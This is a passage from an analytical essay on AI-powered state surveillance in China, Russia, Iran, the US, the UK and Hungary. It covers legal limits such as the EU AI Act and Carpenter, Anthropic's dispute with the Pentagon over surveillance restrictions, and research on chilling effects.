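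This is the best available evidence that surveillance can replace some welfare, but it has several weaknesses. The budget data cover only two years after the first phase, which relied mostly on databases rather than AI. Xu used government awards for excellent work to identify the prefectures that finished early, and these prefectures may have differed in other ways. Pilot counties also produced less grain and cotton. Xu treats this as a sign of lower public investment in farming, but these counties may have been urbanizing faster. By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because people had learned to hide.

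China as a whole expanded rural health insurance and pensions while building these systems, and in 2021 the government announced that it had ended extreme rural poverty by its own standard. A state can therefore reduce poverty greatly while surveilling its people heavily. But China needed its workers throughout this period. If Carvalho is right that elites also pay for welfare because they need workers, a government with both surveillance and full automation could cut welfare much more than these counties did.

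### Xinjiang, Russia and Iran

China has used surveillance most intensively in Xinjiang, a northwestern region where many Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and identifies people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch examined the code of the platform's mobile app in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app flagged people who used unusually large amounts of electricity, avoided using their own front door or rarely spoke to their neighbors. It also treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

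In one week in June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang, according to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which the government called training centers, and held another 706 as criminal suspects.

A system can be very inaccurate and still be useful for repression. Suppose a region has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are organizing resistance. A system that identifies 90 percent of the organizers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will list about 900 organizers and 100,000 innocent people. This list would be almost useless to a police force that needed evidence, but a government willing to detain everyone on it could still remove most of the organizers and would frighten the rest of the population.

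The effect of surveillance in Xinjiang can't be separated from the effect of mass detention. Researchers estimate that the government detained a million people or more. Much of the technology was also simple. Looking for people who use too much electricity doesn't require advanced AI, and officials gathered a lot of the data by hand. The government also sent more than a million officials to visit and stay with local families, which is closer to the Stasi's methods than to an automated police state.

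Russia has used facial recognition against individual protesters. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a jailed activist. Police found pictures of the protest on the messaging service Telegram, and a week later they arrested Glukhin in the metro. A court fined him 20,000 rubles, then about $300, for failing to notify the authorities of a one-person demonstration that involved a "quickly assembled object".

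In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, since Russian law did not require them to record its use. The judges inferred that they had used it from how quickly the police had found him and from the government's failure to deny it clearly. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, the organization behind the court, so the ruling had little practical effect there.

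Police in Moscow have also used the technology before protests happen. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, documented more than 100 cases in 2022 in which police stopped people in the metro to keep them away from possible demonstrations. This could deter many others, because anyone who has attended a protest in the past now risks being detained on the way to work. But Russia also introduced long prison sentences that year for criticizing the war in Ukraine, so it is hard to tell how much the cameras reduced protest in Moscow.

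Iran uses surveillance to enforce its headscarf rule in everyday life. Protests spread across the country in September 2022 after Mahsa Amini, a young woman arrested over her headscarf, died in police custody. The following spring, police announced that they would use cameras to identify women who didn't cover their hair. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities also used drones, facial recognition at a university entrance and an app called Nazer. The app lets police and approved members of the public report a car in which a woman isn't wearing a headscarf. The car's owner receives a warning by text message, and police can impound the car if it happens again.

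This kind of punishment takes little police work because no officer has to confront anyone. Yet many women in Tehran continued to go out without a headscarf. In December 2024 the government postponed a stricter law, partly because officials feared more protests. Iran could identify many of the women who broke the headscarf rule, but too many women broke it for the government to enforce it fully.

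### Exports of surveillance AI

Governments that can't develop these systems can buy them. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 international deals made between 2008 and 2021. China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. China's sales of these systems leaned more toward autocracies and weak democracies than its sales of other advanced technologies did, while American sales showed no such tendency.

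Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. A one standard deviation rise in unrest raised the probability of a deal that year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and purchases of other advanced Chinese technologies did not follow the same pattern. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. This fits the step of the pessimistic scenario in which governments respond to unrest with surveillance, at least where democracy is already weak.

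The technology's effect once it arrives is less clear. Elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues think a government's decision to tighten control could explain both the purchases and the decline. These governments also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest. A similar but less certain decline accompanied purchases of American surveillance AI, so stopping Chinese exports might only lead some governments to switch suppliers.

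Of the 21 countries that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. This difference rests on only six countries. If those six were spread at random across all 44, the heavy buyers would include one or none of them about 11 percent of the time. The number of deals also doesn't show whether a government installed the system properly or had enough trained staff to use it.

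### Where surveillance has failed

AI surveillance depends on data about what people write and do, and repression gives them a reason to hide it. If critics censor themselves, an AI system has fewer examples of real criticism to learn from and becomes worse at recognizing it. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this problem the "digital dictator's dilemma" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Chen and Zhan describe another limit in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* They argue that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday life, but that this effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk of breaking rules.

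Local officials can make the information problem worse by using surveillance to keep bad news from their superiors. In 2022 several small banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings, and depositors began traveling to the provincial capital to protest. Officials there switched 1,317 depositors' Covid health codes to red, which barred them from public transport and most buildings even though they weren't infected. This caused a national scandal, and the authorities punished five officials. In July many depositors protested anyway. Men in plain clothes beat them, and a day later the authorities announced they would start repaying the money.

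Surveillance failed on a much larger scale that November. A fire in an apartment building killed ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and many people believed that Covid restrictions had trapped the victims. Residents of Urumqi, one of the most closely watched cities in the world, marched in protest, and demonstrations spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities within days. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for censorship software to detect. Surveillance worked better after the protests, when police used phone location data and cameras to find people who had been there, and detained some of them over the following weeks. In early December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The policy was already failing for other reasons, so the protests may only have hastened its end.

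Surveillance also can't stop protests if the police or army won't act. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's opposition, but when about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Bangladesh's government had spent heavily on intercepting phone and internet traffic. In July 2024, when many graduates were struggling to find work, students protested against a quota that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for descendants of independence fighters. The UN's human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died, most of them shot by security forces. The protests kept growing, the army refused to keep firing on crowds, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country in August.

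A currency collapse set off protests in Iran in late December 2025, and they spread across the country despite the government's cameras and phone monitoring. In January 2026 the authorities cut off the internet, and security forces killed thousands of people. Surveillance had not prevented an uprising over economic hardship, but the government could still clear the streets because its forces were willing to shoot.

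## AI surveillance in democracies and the limits on it

Elected governments are adopting AI surveillance too, mostly to enforce immigration law and catch wanted criminals, and rarely because of economic unrest. But a government can use a system built to deport people or solve burglaries against protesters without buying anything new, so the limits on its use matter more than its original purpose.

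### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Law enforcement was the most common use of AI at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people in the country illegally.

Since May 2025, agents of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) have used an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by pointing a phone at them. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the app's purpose as confirming identities in the field. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images and that agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. Illinois and Chicago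 allege in a lawsuit that ICE has used it more than 100,000 times. According to an internal document described by Vanderbilt Law School, people can't refuse a scan, and the department keeps the images for 15 years, even those of citizens.

Civil liberties groups objected in a letter published by the privacy organization EPIC (2025) that ICE was treating a facial recognition match as proof of immigration status. The Department of Homeland Security's last known policy had not allowed agents to act on a match alone.

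Another system, ELITE, comes from the data company Palantir. Tech Policy Press says it uses generative AI to pull addresses from records and warrants, then shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a score for how reliable each address is. Agents can use the map to choose neighborhoods for raids. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires for ELITE.

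Some of this surveillance now reaches people who aren't immigrants. Records described in *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) show that ICE has analyzed voter data on a large scale, investigated nonprofits and planned to move its enriched election data into ELITE. Court records from a lawsuit over people who observed ICE operations in Maine show that information ICE holds about a person can be used in border screening (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). Someone who films an arrest could later face questions at an airport. These records show what the systems make possible, but not how often agents have used them to punish critics.

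### Live facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition compares every face that passes a camera with a watch list and alerts nearby officers within seconds if one matches. London's Metropolitan Police use it to find people wanted by the police or the courts. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), published by the force, reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, more than a quarter of them connected with violence against women and girls.

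The Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in 2025, or one for every 250,000. In 2026 the force won a court case over whether its use of facial recognition was lawful. In the year to September 2025, the system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them black, but none was arrested, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten is a small number, but even if a quarter of the people passing the cameras were black, chance alone would produce eight or more black people among the ten only about once in 2,400 times. Bias in the software or the makeup of the watch lists could explain the pattern.

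Accuracy makes the technology more useful for repression as well as for policing. In the earlier example, a system that wrongly flagged 1 percent of a region's 10 million people listed 100,000 innocent people. At London's error rate, it would list about 40. A government could then pick out organizers without detaining many bystanders, which might provoke less anger.

### Whether surveillance reduces crime

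Supporters of live facial recognition can point to dangerous people whom the police would otherwise have missed. In Croydon, in south London, police attached cameras to lampposts and buildings for six months from October 2025. They made 173 arrests in 24 operations, about one every 35 minutes, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Those arrested included people wanted for kidnap and rape. The Metropolitan Police said crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than a year earlier.

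The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime from the previous year is much weaker evidence that the cameras reduce crime, because crime might have fallen without them.

Better-designed studies also suggest that surveillance can reduce crime. In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared trends in 268 American cities and linked police use of facial recognition to lower rates of violent crime and homicide. But cities choose when to adopt the technology and may change their policing in other ways at the same time, so facial recognition may not explain the difference. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), by Eric Piza and colleagues, combined 40 years of research on ordinary security cameras and found about 13 percent less crime in places with cameras than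 in comparison areas. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime.

These benefits give voters a reason to accept surveillance even if they distrust the government. Because of the benefits, democracies will also probably keep building these systems whether or not AI makes anyone poorer.

### Hungary's ban on Pride

Hungary went further than Britain by allowing facial recognition against people whose only offense was attending a peaceful march. In March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that break a 2021 law against showing homosexuality to children. It also let police use facial recognition to identify people who commit any petty offense, including going to a banned assembly. The maximum fine was 200,000 forints, then about $550.

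Police banned that June's Budapest Pride and put up extra cameras along the route. Organizers estimated that between 100,000 and 200,000 people marched anyway, several times the previous record. In July the police said they would not take action against participants. The following January, prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, for his part in organizing the march.

The government could have fined many of the marchers, but that would have been risky less than a year before an election. Iran had a similar problem with its headscarf rule because too many women broke it for the state to punish them all. In Hungary the threat may even have increased turnout, because it turned a Pride march into a protest for the right to assemble. A smaller march, or one far from an election, would have had less protection.

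### Unrest as a reason for surveillance

Hungary's law concerned sexuality, not economic hardship. The democratic case closest to the pessimistic scenario comes from India. In January 2021, farmers who feared that new agricultural laws would lower their incomes drove tractors into Delhi, and some of them stormed the Red Fort. Delhi police said they were using facial recognition to identify suspects. They already had the technology, so the protest did not prompt them to acquire it.

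Elsewhere, unrest with other causes has had the same effect. In August 2024, false rumors about the killer of three girls set off anti-immigration riots in the UK, although several of the worst-affected towns were poor. After the riots, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised wider use of facial recognition. In 2020, Dataminr, a company whose AI scans social media, sent American police alerts about racial justice protests.

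Employers have a more direct economic motive to watch people. In September 2020 Amazon advertised for intelligence analysts whose duties included tracking "labor organizing threats", then withdrew the ads and said it had posted them by mistake. Opponents of data centers meet mostly in public, and police can arrest someone at a council meeting without AI. AI surveillance would matter more if they turned to sabotage, because police would then want to know who was planning it.

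Elected governments sometimes respond to unrest with AI surveillance, but economic unrest explains little of what they have bought so far. Rich democracies haven't had mass unrest over lost jobs, so nobody knows how they would react to it.

### What European law prohibits

The EU's AI Act has the best-known legal limit on AI surveillance. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places, with three exceptions:

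1. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation.
2. They may try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack.
3. They may look for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

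Attending a banned march is nowhere near serious enough for any of these exceptions. But the prohibition covers only identification without significant delay. If police record a crowd and compare the pictures with a database the next day, weaker rules apply, which require authorization but not such a serious crime. Hungary's police send images to a forensic institute for comparison, so civil liberties groups and the government could disagree about which rules apply. The weaker rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

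Identifying protesters the next day can suppress protest nearly as well as identifying them on the spot, because people who expect a fine or a visit from the police have the same reason to stay at home. The EU AI Act also exempts systems used only for national security, and a frightened government might describe its response to mass unrest that way. Britain is outside the EU, so its police don't have to follow the Act.

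### Carpenter and the data market

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. For decades American courts held that it didn't cover information people had given to a company, such as the numbers they dialed. The Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records without a warrant. The court ruled five to four that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of such records, because the records reveal so much about a person's life.

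The ruling was narrow: the court said it wasn't questioning conventional tools such as security cameras, and it didn't address national security. The ruling also concerned records that the government forces a company to hand over, but much of the same information is for sale, because phone apps collect people's locations and sell them to data brokers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it didn't think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 that would have required one, but the Senate never voted on it.

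Data brokers usually remove names, but this offers little protection. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013). Four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Someone who knows where a person sleeps, works and worships can therefore often find that person's whole record. Doing this for millions of people used to take too many analysts, but AI can now do much of the work.

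The Department of Defense regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, according to a letter by Senator Warren (2026). So a government can promise to obey the law and still learn a great deal about its citizens. This was the main issue in a dispute between the department and one of its AI suppliers.

### Anthropic's refusal

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary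 Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon held that a supplier must not have a veto over military decisions. One official said Anthropic expected the department to call it in real time if it needed an exception, which would be a serious drawback during an operation. A spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

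On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and said he would otherwise declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also suggested he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

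Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws, and the results conflict. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The judge found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, since they had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude and kept negotiating after the designation. Anthropic also presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it couldn't alter or shut down a model the military was already using.

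On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other designation. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings before.

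Both decisions concern how the government may treat a company that refuses to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance, and leave open whether the government may use AI for that purpose. Even the California judge accepted that the Pentagon can buy AI from any supplier it chooses.

### What other companies accepted

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other suppliers to use their technology on classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection. Warren complains that the Pentagon has disclosed little about the terms except that they allow all "lawful operational use".

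More is known about two of the contracts, OpenAI's and Google's. OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* describes Google's, based on a report by The Information.

| Company | Limit on domestic surveillance | How the company could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | No mass surveillance of Americans | Only through the contract, since it couldn't see or block what the military did |
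| OpenAI | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | It runs the models in the cloud with its own filters and has staff with security clearance involved |
| Google, as reported | The AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | It has no veto over lawful use and must adjust its filters on request |

On paper, OpenAI has better means of enforcement than Anthropic had, but the wording of its contract is weak. The EFF, a digital rights group, points out that a ban on "deliberate" surveillance leaves room for information about Americans that agencies collect incidentally while watching someone else. A lawyer quoted by Fortune (2026) warned that the government could change the policies the contract refers to. OpenAI replies that the contract is tied to the policies as they stand today. In the published text, however,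 only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date, and the passage on intelligence refers only to "applicable" directives.

OpenAI added its clause about purchased data on 2 March, three days after Anthropic's expulsion and amid heavy criticism. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have improved a competitor's contract, even though it didn't stop the Pentagon from getting AI.

A company's refusal to work with a government is a weak check when other companies can take its place. Suppose a government can choose among nine equally good companies, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all nine refuse is 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent. In 2018 Google's employees forced it to leave Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, but the project continued without Google. According to Fortune (2026), Google's leaders went ahead with the new Pentagon deal in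 2026 although close to 600 employees opposed it. The Pentagon contracts also don't restrict ELITE or Mobile Fortify, which belong to a different department, whereas laws can bind every supplier and every agency at once.

### Does being watched deter lawful behavior?

Surveillance can weaken opposition even if the government never punishes anyone, because people may avoid lawful activities they think could get them into trouble. Researchers call this a chilling effect.

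The best-known study of whether surveillance deters lawful activity is Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016). In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. Penney compared monthly traffic to 48 terrorism-related English Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as car bombs and the Taliban, before and after the news. Over 32 months of data, views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the calculation, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Traffic to other groups of articles showed no similar drop. Because reading an encyclopedia is legal, the drop is consistent with a chilling effect, but interest in terrorism may also have been fading for other reasons.

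Other studies of the same event found smaller effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. In an early version of their study, searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by about two percentage points. Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) found that people's use of privacy tools and settings hardly changed.

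Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from that of other news. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 Americans a fictional Facebook post about airstrikes, after reminding some of them that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made people less willing to give their opinion mainly if they thought most others disagreed with them and they considered the surveillance justified. The study measured what people said they would do, and a reminder on a screen is much milder than a police camera.

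None of these studies measured attendance at protests. Budapest Pride shows that the threat of facial recognition can completely fail to deter people when a crowd is large and angry enough. The threat might work better against a small rally of laid-off workers, who would be part of a smaller crowd and might be applying for jobs with employers who could see the pictures.

Surveillance can also deter people from claiming benefits. Between 2008 and 2014, an American program called Secure Communities checked the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested against immigration records. In *Fear and the Safety Net* (2022), Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang used the program's gradual spread across the country to measure its effect on benefit enrollment. As it reached new areas, fewer Hispanic citizens enrolled in food stamps and subsidized health insurance, although they couldn't be deported. The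 effect was strongest in households that included noncitizens. ELITE now draws on data from the federal health department, which could give such families a new reason not to apply. If AI displaces many workers, some could go without benefits they are legally entitled to because they fear who will see their applications.
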